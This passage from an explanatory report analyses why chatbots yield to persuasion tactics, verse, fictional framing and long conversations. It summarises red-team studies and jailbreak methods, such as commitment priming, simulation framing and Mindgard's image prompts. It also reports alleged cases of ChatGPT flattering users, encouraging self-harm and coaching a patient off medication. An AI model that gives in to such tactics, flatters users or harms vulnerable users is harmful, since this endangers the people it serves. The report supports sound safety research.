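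A failure at OpenAI fits this explanation. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Changing the rewards was thus enough to make an existing model much more agreeable.

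The problem continued after the rollback. In May 2025, according to Understanding AI, GPT-4o praised a Canadian recruiter's amateur ideas about mathematics as "incredibly insightful". Over the following weeks, it suggested that his work could break all known computer encryption.

Both cases involve agreeing with a user's opinions, which is different from helping with a dangerous request. The same feedback process also teaches models to refuse, so it can explain jailbreaks only if the reward for being agreeable sometimes outweighs the reward for refusing, perhaps because a disguised request looks harmless to the rater as well. Human approval does not explain emergent misalignment, which can appear after training on example replies that no person has rated.

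Human feedback could still work through personas, since sycophancy has its own persona vector and rewarding agreement may make an eager-to-please character the default. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that post-training suppressed persona traits mainly at the stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training on preferences can therefore weaken a trait as well as strengthen it, depending on which replies it rewards.

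### Safety training that covers too little

A simpler possibility is that persuasion works mainly because it takes a conversation outside the situations that safety training covers. Pretraining includes almost every subject and style that people write in, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples.

Models are open to persuasion partly because developers train them for two goals that can conflict. A model should follow instructions, including instructions to play a part, but it should also refuse harmful requests. BBC Science Focus attributes inappropriate replies to models being designed to try to help with every query. If a user puts a harmful request inside a story, the model can follow the instruction by continuing the story, or it can refuse. Its response may depend on whether the request more closely resembles its training examples of following instructions or those of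 refusing.

Gaps in safety training are another part of the explanation. A model may understand a request in an unusual language or format because pretraining included similar text. If the safety examples didn't include anything like it, the model may be able to answer the request without having learned to refuse it. This is consistent with Anthropic's tests of its first classifiers, in which refusal training alone stopped few of the red-teamers' reworded prompts.

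Refusal may also depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. A model produces one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(reply) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

Safety training can make a refusal very likely at the first token. But if a reply begins with agreement, the rest has to follow from it, and in human writing people who have just agreed to help usually do help. A model might begin with a refusal 99 times in 100 and still rarely switch to refusing in the remaining case. Marks and colleagues report that many jailbreaks rely on this tendency.

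Some of the best evidence that safety training is thin comes from attacks that no person would find persuasive. Researchers have used automated searches to find strings of near-nonsense that make open models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that these strings work by suggesting a more willing character. They attribute the effect to a flaw in the underlying model that distorts how it plays the assistant, and they point out that the search selects strings that make a reply open with agreement.

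But thin safety training doesn't explain why some messages work better than others. Meincke and colleagues compared each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context, and the persuasive version did better on average. A gap in safety training would let both versions through equally often unless the model also responded to the social cue. Safety training is also thinner in some areas than others, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided continuing weapon instructions even outside a conversation. Developers may have trained more thoroughly against the worst harms than against lesser ones.

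### Predictions that would separate the explanations

These explanations can all be partly true. A user's claim of expertise might make the model more likely to take on an obliging character, training on human feedback might have made that character more common, and shallow safety training might fail to stop it from complying. But the explanations lead to different predictions about the stage of training at which susceptibility first appears and what else changes when a model complies.

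| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated social patterns | Base models already respond to authority, favours and commitments much as people do | The responses appear only after post-training |
| Persona selection | Persuasion also changes tone, self-description and answers to unrelated questions | Compliance rises while everything else stays the same |
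| Rewarded agreeableness | Susceptibility grows during training on human preferences, along with agreement with false claims | Models are just as easy to persuade before that stage |
| Thin safety training | Unfamiliar formats work about as well as social cues, and wider safety examples close the gap | Social cues keep their advantage over equally unfamiliar neutral text |

It is hard to compare how easily a model is persuaded at different stages of training, because a base model has no trained refusals for a user to overcome. Researchers would have to measure something else, such as whether one character in a dialogue grants another a harmless favour. They could then repeat the same dialogues after each stage of post-training.

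Susceptibility to persuasion may come from both pretraining and post-training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much attributes of a persona, such as gender, change a model's answers before and after different kinds of training. The effects usually kept the same direction as in the base model, but their average size ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the original. In the open model OLMo-3, training on example conversations strengthened 157 of 171 effects, while the effects of gender became smaller. If susceptibility to persuasion behaves similarly, pretraining would determine which cues influence a model, and post-training would determine how strongly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that values deliberately added during pretraining had little effect on behaviour until post-training.

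A more direct test would combine two of the experiments above. Lu and colleagues limited movement along the assistant axis, but they tested the limit only on role-based jailbreaks, not on flattery or appeals to authority. Meincke and colleagues tested flattery and authority but did not measure what happened inside the models. Researchers could run the persuasion prompts and their matched controls on an open model, with and without the limit. If the limit removed most of the difference between the persuasive prompts and their controls, that would strongly support persona selection. If the difference stayed the same, persona selection might still explain role-play jailbreaks, but it would explain ordinary persuasion poorly.

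## How much do ordinary persuasion tactics change what models do?

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted the ways people win agreement into seven principles, such as citing an expert or doing someone a favour first. He also helped Meincke and colleagues test whether these principles work on language models, in a study published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. Across 126,000 conversations, the researchers asked three models for help that the models were supposed to refuse. The models gave it 35.3% of the time after a control message and 51.3% of the time after a persuasive one.

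The researchers call this behaviour "parahuman". Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used the word in *Call Me A Jerk*, a pilot for the later study, to mean acting in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behaviour. The word describes only what a model does, such as responding to praise as if it liked being praised, and not whether it likes anything.

### The 2026 experiment

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. Every conversation included a request for instructions to make one of six regulated substances: five drugs of different types and one chemical used to make drugs.

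For each principle, the researchers wrote one persuasive prompt and one matched control. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt versions made 252 combinations, and they ran 500 conversations for each.

Another language model graded the replies on three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance. A reply that named ingredients but left out key details, such as quantities, counted as partial compliance. A reply that included those details counted as full compliance.

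The table shows the results for each principle. Each rate covers 9,000 conversations.

| Principle | What the persuasive version relies on | Control | Persuasive | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Respect for an expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | An earlier, smaller request that the model granted | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour the user has done | 24% | 31% | 7 |
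| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A shared identity or close bond | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Models complied more often with the persuasive version in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of these differences were statistically significant. Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, a unity cue raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with one request from 6% to 66%.

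The overall result can sound larger or smaller depending on how it is expressed. The chance of compliance rose by 16 percentage points, or a bit less than half of its original value. The odds, which are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of non-compliance, nearly doubled:

control odds = 0.353 / 0.647 ≈ 0.55

persuasive odds = 0.513 / 0.487 ≈ 1.05

The ratio is about 1.9. Knowledge at Wharton says that the odds more than doubled, which is slightly too high for these pooled rates.

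Commitment also accounts for a large part of the average difference, which is about 16 points across all seven principles and about 12 points across the other six.

The 16-point difference is less precise than the number of conversations makes it look, because the models were responding to only seven pairs of prompts, reused with different substances. The margin of error is about half a point if it counts only the randomness of the models' replies. If we treat the seven differences in the table as a small sample of all the persuasion tactics someone might try, the 95% range is about 6 to 26 points. This range is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the seven principles for being well known. It still suggests that persuasion had a real effect on these models, but that another set of prompts could produce a noticeably different average.

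### Why the pilot found a larger effect

The 2025 pilot used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. They then ran a follow-up with the larger GPT-4o, with requests involving four insults and three drugs.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Three reasoning models |
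|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations behind the rates | 28,000 | 54,000 | 126,000 |
| Control | 33.4% | 23% | 35.3% |
| Persuasive | 72.1% | 33% | 51.3% |
| Odds multiplied by | about 5.2 | about 1.6 | about 1.9 |

The GPT-4o figures exclude 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of these, GPT-4o always complied with the control version, so persuasion could not increase compliance. In the other 10, it never complied with either version. Including all 49 combinations would reduce the average gain from 10 points to at most 6.

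Meincke and colleagues say the smaller effect in 2026 isn't surprising, because the pilot used a smaller model without reasoning and an easier request, the insult. The claim about an easier request doesn't fit their own data very well. Half of the pilot's conversations involved a drug request, and persuasion raised compliance with it by 38 points, compared with 39 for the insult. With the control prompts, GPT-4o mini also complied with the drug request more often than with the insult.

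The 2026 study shows that persuasion can still work when a model reasons, but not whether reasoning made the newer models more resistant. It used different models, substances, prompts and grading rules from the pilot, and it didn't repeat the conversations with reasoning turned off. Reasoning also can't explain why persuasion affected GPT-4o much less than GPT-4o mini, since neither model reasons before answering.

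Whether reasoning makes replies safer seems to depend on the model. *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* compares the same models with reasoning on and off. On illicit requests set in the United States, reasoning raised the share of safe replies from 58% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 50% to 44% for a small Qwen model. On requests set in China, it raised the share for both. These figures are for illicit requests in general and don't measure the effect of persuasion.

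### Persuasion compared with simply asking

The matched controls are good for testing whether a model responds to a particular cue. They don't show whether persuasion works better than simply asking, because most of the controls also contain extra text, such as a short scene or some background.

The commitment control is an exception. In the example Meincke and colleagues published, it consists of the request alone. The models complied with it 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive versions for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity.

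For unity, compliance was 47% with the plain request, 23% with the control text around it, and 45% when that text included the unity cue. The cue raised compliance by 22 points, but this only roughly offset the drop from the surrounding text. Across the six principles other than commitment, compliance with the persuasive versions averaged 46%, about the same as with plain requests.

This weakens the researchers' conclusion that a malicious user with no technical skill can use well-known tactics to raise the chance of getting dangerous help. The conclusion seems true of commitment, social proof and scarcity as the team worded them. For the other four principles, a user would have done at least as well with the plain request. The result is still relevant to the idea that models learn social patterns from human writing, because the models did respond to the cues.

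In the pilot, wording that the researchers hadn't intended to be persuasive changed GPT-4o mini's compliance by up to 99 points, far more than most of the principles did. Across the seven control prompts, compliance with the drug request ranged from 0.7% for the plain request to 99.9% for the control for liking. Adding flattery changed that 99.9% to 99.6%. Such large differences between control prompts are what one would expect if the model's safety training depended heavily on how a request was phrased.

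Some of the pilot's controls also contained a weaker or opposite cue instead of no cue. In those cases, a difference in compliance between the two versions could mean that the persuasive cue raised it, the control cue lowered it, or both. The researchers say that small changes in wording might alter the results and that nobody should use their figures to rank the principles.

### Commitment or precedent?

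Commitment had the largest effect in both studies. In the pilot, it raised compliance to 100% for both requests. Psychologists call this tactic foot-in-the-door. People who have agreed to something small tend to agree to something larger later, perhaps to stay consistent.

To reproduce this with a model, Meincke and colleagues first made an easier request of the same kind, which the model granted. The conversation then contained an example of the model doing almost exactly what the user wanted next, and the model may have continued the pattern. If so, the result would mostly reflect the effect of that example rather than social pressure.

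Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models to single out a real institution for criticism, which they often declined to do. In one condition, the models first answered a harmless factual question on the same subject, and compliance fell in all nine, by about 18 points on average.

The nine included all three models from the 2026 persuasion study. After the harmless question, compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46.0% to 11.5% for GPT-5 mini, and from 14.2% to 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. So an earlier friendly exchange is not enough to make these models more compliant. The earlier answer probably has to resemble the one the user wants next, as it did in the commitment condition.

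This fits the precedent explanation, but it doesn't rule out commitment. A person who has answered a factual question hasn't committed to criticising anyone, so the human version of the theory wouldn't predict a rise in compliance either, though it also wouldn't predict such a large fall. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by comparing the effect of a model's own earlier answer with the effect of the same answer attributed to a different assistant. Both answers would set a precedent, but the model would have committed only to its own.

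Meincke and colleagues treat the result as persuasion because, on the surface, the tactic works the same way on people and models. For a developer who wants to prevent it, the cause may matter less than the size of the effect. But the cause matters for the claim that models have absorbed human social habits, and the 12-point average without commitment is the safer figure to use for that claim.

### Borderline requests, small models and an automated judge

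To choose their six substances, the researchers started from US government lists of regulated drugs and chemicals, grouped the candidates by type and tested how often models would help with each one. They then picked one from each group that models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused.

This was a sensible way to make an effect measurable, because if a model always refuses, an experiment can't distinguish a useless tactic from one that is slightly too weak. But this choice means the 16 points apply to borderline requests, where a small push is most likely to change the outcome.

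The same change in odds has a much smaller effect when the chance of compliance is already near 0% or 100%. If persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.9 for every request, a 35% chance would rise to about 51%, a 1% chance to about 2%, and a 90% chance to about 95%. Real effects are less regular. In the pilot, commitment raised compliance with the drug request from 0.7% to 100%, while some of GPT-4o's refusals didn't change at all.

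Meincke and colleagues say that the increase appeared whether a substance's starting rate was high or low. But all six substances had starting rates within the range the researchers had selected, and none of the requests involved weapons, which several developers protect against more strictly. The study gives little indication of how persuasion would affect requests about weapons.

The results also may not apply to the same companies' largest models. The researchers describe all three models they tested as frontier models, but each was a smaller, cheaper version in its company's range. The follow-up with GPT-4o suggests that a larger model may be harder to persuade.

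The researchers compared the judge model's scores with those of two people and found a correlation of about 0.73, which they consider strong agreement. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that this check covered 70 conversations. Since the judge applied the same scale to both versions, ordinary mistakes would tend to make the difference between them look smaller. Such mistakes would exaggerate the difference only if the judge gave more generous scores to the kind of reply that persuasive prompts produced.

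It is less clear how harmful the replies were. Dolan says the two main rates are the share of conversations in which the models complied "in some capacity", which suggests that the rates include partial answers. The scale also measures how specific a reply is, but specific instructions can be wrong. So the 51.3% isn't necessarily the share of users who would have received a working recipe.

### When a model notices the tactic

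Some of the models' written reasoning referred to the persuasion directly. In the liking condition, one model's reasoning included the words "the user is trying to butter me up". Two of the researchers, Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, told Dolan that when newer models detect a tactic, they do the opposite of what the user wants and compliance rates "plummet". The team had to make some of its cues less obvious to get an effect from these models.

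This complicates the idea that ordinary persuasion is enough. If the researchers settled on their final wording after more obvious versions had failed, the 16 points measure the effect of tactics that experts had refined for these models. An ordinary user who tried blunt flattery or an invented deadline might get a smaller effect, or a negative one. Jordan says the team preregistered the study, recording its plans in advance. That protects against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards, but the prompts could still have gone through several versions before then.

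Meincke and Shapiro compare the models' reaction to that of people, who also resist when they notice someone trying to manipulate them. They mention another human-like pattern, in which telling a model that a survey of people supports a request makes it more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AI systems has no effect. In the pilot, however, a social-proof message about other language models raised compliance with the drug request from 1.0% to 17.5%. The newer models may differ from GPT-4o mini, or the effect may depend on the wording.

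The researchers noted that the pilot's effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social-science experiments. A model can thus respond to the same cues as people, but to a different degree.

### Tests by other researchers

Several other studies have found that social cues change how models respond to harmful requests, although none of them repeats the 2026 experiment exactly.

A medical study provides some independent support for the effect of authority. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, models received unsafe orders about patients in more than ten million simulated decisions, and about 11.7% of the outputs were harmful. The rate was highest for prompts that conveyed authority or assigned responsibility to someone else, and lowest for control prompts. The differences between conditions were small but very consistent, closer to the 10-point effect of authority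 in the 2026 study than to the pilot's results.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one model made an unsafe request of another, and the researchers varied which one had the higher status. Models in the lower-status role complied more often. The requests came from a public test set that includes fairly mild material, such as a dirty joke, so the result may not apply to dangerous instructions.

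*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) also reports that persuasive wording can significantly increase harmful output, but that the most effective persuasion principles differed between models.

Persistence alone seems to be a weak tactic, at least for changing what a model says is true. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which users repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. The seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. This result limits the general claim that models give in to pressure, but it doesn't contradict the other 2026 study, because the test didn't involve asking for help that models are supposed to refuse.

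The clearest contrary evidence comes from Jordan's main experiment, in August 2026. It tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is turned down and then asks for less. In the original 1975 experiment, this raised people's agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan had each model refuse a large request to criticise institutions, then made the smaller version.

| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request |
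|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |

Claude Opus 5 and three other Claude models responded much as people do. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less compliant, while the small changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. All of these models learned from large amounts of human writing, so that can't by itself explain why the tactic worked on some and backfired on others. Differences in post-training are a more likely reason, although Jordan didn't test this.

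The experiment's 60 requests all followed one pattern and asked only for an opinion, and Jordan warns against drawing conclusions from them about persuasion in general. When Jordan tried the technique on requests that six of the models had refused in public safety tests, compliance did not rise significantly in any of the six, and it fell by 13 points in Claude Opus 5.

The content of a request mattered much more than the tactic. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then complied every time with 263 of them.

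## How do fiction, role-play and long conversations lead to disturbing content?

The models in Jordan's experiment usually separated explanation from usable instructions when requests were plain, and developers need models to do the same in fiction. Crime novels, war films and horror stories are full of cruelty, and most people who ask a chatbot for help with one just want a good story. A rule against dark themes would hinder them, and it would still miss dangerous instructions in a cheerful story.

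### Judging what a text can do

A better rule is to judge the text by what someone could do with it outside the story. A novelist might ask for a chapter in which a pharmacist poisons her husband. The chapter can show her fear and his growing suspicion without naming a substance or a dose. Another user might ask for a nursery rhyme that contains a complete recipe for a poison. Only the rhyme would help a real poisoner, even though it is more pleasant to read.

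| | Nothing a reader could use | Usable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Dark theme | The pharmacist's chapter | The same chapter with a working recipe |
| Mild theme | An ordinary nursery rhyme | A nursery rhyme with a working recipe |

Developers want to block the right-hand column, which requires a rule about effects. A rule about themes would block the top row instead. OpenAI's rules for restricted content are already based on effects, so they never allow a drug recipe, even in an artistic setting.

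Gore and erotica are harder to judge because OpenAI allows them in suitable contexts, and the model often has to infer the context from only a few words. A film student planning a shot and someone who wants to frighten a classmate could both ask for the same picture of a murder scene.

Writing can also harm a reader without giving instructions. A story in which death brings peace is ordinary literature to most people, but it could be dangerous for someone thinking about suicide. To judge that risk, a model needs to know something about the reader, but a single request rarely reveals much.

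Users can also disguise a real task as a fictional one. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes a test by researchers at the University of Technology Sydney. They got a commercial model to produce a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party by calling the task a simulation. The campaign included images, hashtags and posts tailored to particular platforms, and the simulation label would not make them less effective if someone posted them.

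### Requests in verse

A poem can make a harmful request through metaphor, with none of the usual warning signs. If a model's safety training consisted mostly of plainly worded requests, the model may understand a request in verse but not have learned to refuse it, which is one of the gaps described earlier.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 models gave unsafe replies much more often when harmful requests were in verse. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness to other literary and philosophical styles across 31 models. Both teams worked in Italy and shared several members. The Spokesman-Review says the poetry research tested 31 systems, which seems to combine the two studies.

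On a set of 1,200 requests, the average rate of unsafe replies rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse, but the increase varied widely by developer. The rate rose from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's models, from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's, and from 9% to 66% for Google's. As with Jordan's results, differences in post-training seem a more likely reason for these gaps than human writing, which all of the models learned from.

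Smaller models often refused more reliably than larger ones from the same company. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem. If so, a model could become easier to fool as it gets better at reading, unless its safety training also improves.

The poetry study has important limits. The researchers did not find out whether metaphor, metre, unusual vocabulary or storytelling was responsible for the results. They tested the models without the further filters that a commercial product may have. They also counted a reply as unsafe if it complied with a harmful request, so the 43% may include replies of little practical use.

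### Bing's "Sydney"

Models have also produced disturbing content when nobody was trying to get dangerous output. People often attribute these cases to something in the training data. These explanations are easy to propose, since the data includes examples of almost everything, but hard to test because developers don't publish the data.

The first famous case came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose to leave his wife. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. Roose had asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a hidden, darker side of the personality, and the chatbot responded with destructive fantasies. Later it said it loved him, and it kept returning to this when he tried to change the subject.

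In his column, Roose suggested that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. He also suggested that his questions about dark fantasies had made strange replies more likely. Those questions are in the public transcript, but the link to science fiction is a guess. Both explanations could be correct. Asking a machine about its secret desires resembles the start of a familiar kind of story, and a model trained to continue text might continue that story.

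Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company hadn't intended. Within days, it limited each conversation to five turns. A limit like this can help whatever the cause, but it also prevents many useful conversations.

### The ritual conversations

In July 2025 The Atlantic reported that ChatGPT had described rituals in honour of Molech, a deity that the Bible associates with child sacrifice. The conversations began with questions about the deity, and ChatGPT then gave guidance that included self-harm. The journalists got similar replies in more than one conversation.

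WIRED argued that ChatGPT was probably echoing the lore of Warhammer 40,000, a tabletop war game set in a violent far future. Fans and novelists have written extensively about its gods, cults and battles, and one of its planets is called Molech. In WIRED's account, the model reproduced material that its original readers knew was fiction, without the context that made this clear.

WIRED's explanation is plausible, but it is still an inference from similar names and style. Molech also appears in the Bible, in poetry and in writing about the occult, and a model could combine material from all of these sources. To confirm the link to the game, researchers would need to search the training data for similar passages and, ideally, compare the model with one trained without them.

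The source of the language also doesn't explain why the safeguards failed. A model can describe a bloodthirsty cult in a game without encouraging the user to copy it. Even if every word came from Warhammer fans, the guidance on self-harm should have triggered a refusal or a block, because by then the model was addressing a real person.

### Mindgard's images

In June 2026 the BBC reported (full report on MyJoyOnline) that ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.4, had produced violent and sexualised images of people who appeared to be adults. Mindgard, a British company that red-teams AI systems, got the images by slightly altering an instruction that people had been sharing online to get funny results. Some images showed severe injuries, and one showed a frightened woman tied up in a bare room.

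The BBC saw some of these images and how the researchers had prompted ChatGPT to make them. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said the instruction looked innocent and didn't specify a subject, and that the model chose such images of "its own volition". A simpler interpretation is that an image generator has to produce something, so when the user doesn't name a subject, it relies on any hints in the wording. Some of Mindgard's later variations seem to have hinted at graphic content, which would make their results less surprising, but that doesn't explain the first version, which didn't mention the type of content.

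Jim Nightingale, the researcher who discovered the problem, believes that the images reflect the data OpenAI used to train the model. In a general sense this must be true, since a model can't learn what an injury looks like without some source of information. But according to Malwarebytes, he also said that the dead woman in one image was "based on someone", or was a compilation of images of murdered women. This can't be confirmed from the images alone, because a model can combine ordinary photographs, film stills, stage make-up and medical pictures into a scene that matches none of them.

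Mindgard later found the approach also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). This suggests the weakness isn't specific to OpenAI. Both companies may have used similar images in training, or the instruction may have a similar effect on any image generator.

Several safeguards should have stopped the images. Malwarebytes says OpenAI's documentation describes text classifiers that screen image requests and a reasoning model that checks the result before the user sees it. An innocent-looking instruction gives the classifiers little to detect, so blocking the image depends almost entirely on the reasoning model. That model also has to allow for OpenAI's exceptions for art, news and history, which permit some gruesome pictures.

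Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the instruction, but they easily got round the block. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had added safeguards "against this type of prompt". The researchers replied that further small changes still produced worrying images. This suggests that OpenAI had blocked some wordings of the instruction without fixing the underlying weakness. Its early patches against DAN had similarly led users to write new versions.

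### Why long conversations weaken safeguards

A user can also reach disturbing content gradually, without any unusual wording. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of its safeguards for distressed users in the post *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, an Ars Technica article, quotes the company's warning that in a long exchange "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

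Long conversations can lead to disturbing content for several likely reasons. As a conversation grows, the system prompt and any early refusal make up a smaller share of the text, and the model's own replies make up a larger share. Once the model has accepted a bleak premise, those replies can make it more likely to keep accepting it, as also happens with flattery. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can also move a model away from its assistant persona. And if most safety examples are short, the model has had little training in changing course after hundreds of friendly messages.

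The danger can also be spread across messages that seem harmless separately. Asking how late a building's roof stays open is normally trivial, but it may signal a risk of suicide if the same person said an hour earlier that life was no longer worth living. A model that judges only the latest message would miss this, even if its safety training hadn't weakened.

Finally, a long conversation gives a model more opportunities to fail. If each reply has the same small chance p of being unsafe, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in n replies is:

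1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses invented rates to compare a model whose failure rate stays at 0.1% per reply with one whose rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every 100 replies.

| Replies in the conversation | At least one unsafe reply, constant rate | At least one unsafe reply, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 500 | 39% | 83% |

A developer who tested only conversations of ten replies would see no difference between these models. In conversations of 500 replies, the second would produce something unsafe about twice as often as the first. But the first model, with its constant failure rate, would also cause a serious problem eventually, so a late failure doesn't by itself prove that the safeguards had weakened.

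### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they say followed long conversations with ChatGPT. The claims described here are allegations from their complaints.

In the best-known case, Matt and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that, if the harm can be said to have a cause, it resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse or unauthorised use of the product.

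The Ars Technica article reports the lawsuit's claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in these conversations, six times as often as Adam did. The count doesn't distinguish encouragement from offers of help, so the content and order of the messages would show much more about how the safeguards performed.

A lawsuit from October 2026 alleges a slower change. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) says the boy had used ChatGPT for almost three years, mainly for things like homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he asked it whether the ancient philosophy of Stoicism was a cult. His family alleges that over the next three months ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and reinforced harmful ideas about life and death, although it had information about his age.

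Philosophy, like dark fiction, is a legitimate subject, and a school pupil may have good reasons to read about nihilism. No single answer about a philosopher has to break a rule. If the family's account is right, the harm came from the direction of the conversations and their effect on one reader. But the family also says that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither his parents nor the authorities. That would be a different failure, because a single message contained the warning.

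Lawyers filed two other suits at the same time, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that both plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT psychologically manipulated them over several months and that this led to psychosis. In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that GPT-4o coached her off her medication over about 25 days and urged her to keep this from her doctors.

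The parents in the epilepsy case also criticise how OpenAI ranks its rules. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point out that the Model Spec treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. They argue that advice on medication deserved the same hard limit. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the woman had used a model it has since discontinued.

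A firmer rule might have helped, since a user can't override it by asking. But a developer still has to train the model to follow the rule, and the effect of that training, like that of any other, could weaken in a long conversation. A strict ban would also prevent some useful answers, such as telling a patient that stopping a drug suddenly is dangerous.

The chat logs in these cases can show whether ChatGPT broke its own rules and whether its replies got worse over time. It is harder to tell from the logs whether the replies caused a death, because that also depends on the person's health, circumstances and other relationships. Lawsuits also can't show how common such failures are, because people don't sue over conversations that went well.

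### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, combine role-play with very long conversations. Users may talk to the same character every day for months. The chatbot is supposed to stay in character, whereas an ordinary assistant can end a scene and return to its usual manner. If a companion drops its role to give a safety warning, some users will feel that the product has stopped working, so its developer has a commercial reason to avoid interruptions.

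Role-play also makes distress harder to recognise. A user who writes that a character wants to leave this world may be developing a plot or talking about himself. A model that always stays in the story will miss users who are talking about themselves, but stepping out every time will annoy people who are only writing fiction. A sensible compromise is to step out briefly when the words could apply to the user, ask how he is, and continue the story if the answer is reassuring.

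In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, alleging that her 14-year-old son had become dependent on one of its chatbots before he died by suicide. The company later stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Common Sense Media's tests of Grok's companions, described earlier, provide evidence beyond the lawsuit's allegations that such products can become less safe as a conversation continues.

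General-purpose chatbots can become companions too, whether or not their developers intend it. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also trained the model to avoid romantic role-play with users known or believed to be under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships when talking with them.

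### Testing a whole conversation

A traditional safety test gives a model a fixed prompt or dialogue and grades its next reply. This can't show how the model's own answers would have changed the conversation. OpenAI therefore also tests Astra in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with a simulated user who responds to whatever the model writes. OpenAI designs these users to be realistic but adversarial, and grades every reply instead of only the last one.

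OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. The score is the share of the model's replies that follow the safety policies, which can make long conversations sound safer than they are. If 99% of replies were safe and failures were independent, about 63% of 100-reply conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the actual share would be lower. Reporting that share alongside the score would be useful.

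In the tests mentioned earlier, where no single message reveals the user's intent, OpenAI also tries Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations.

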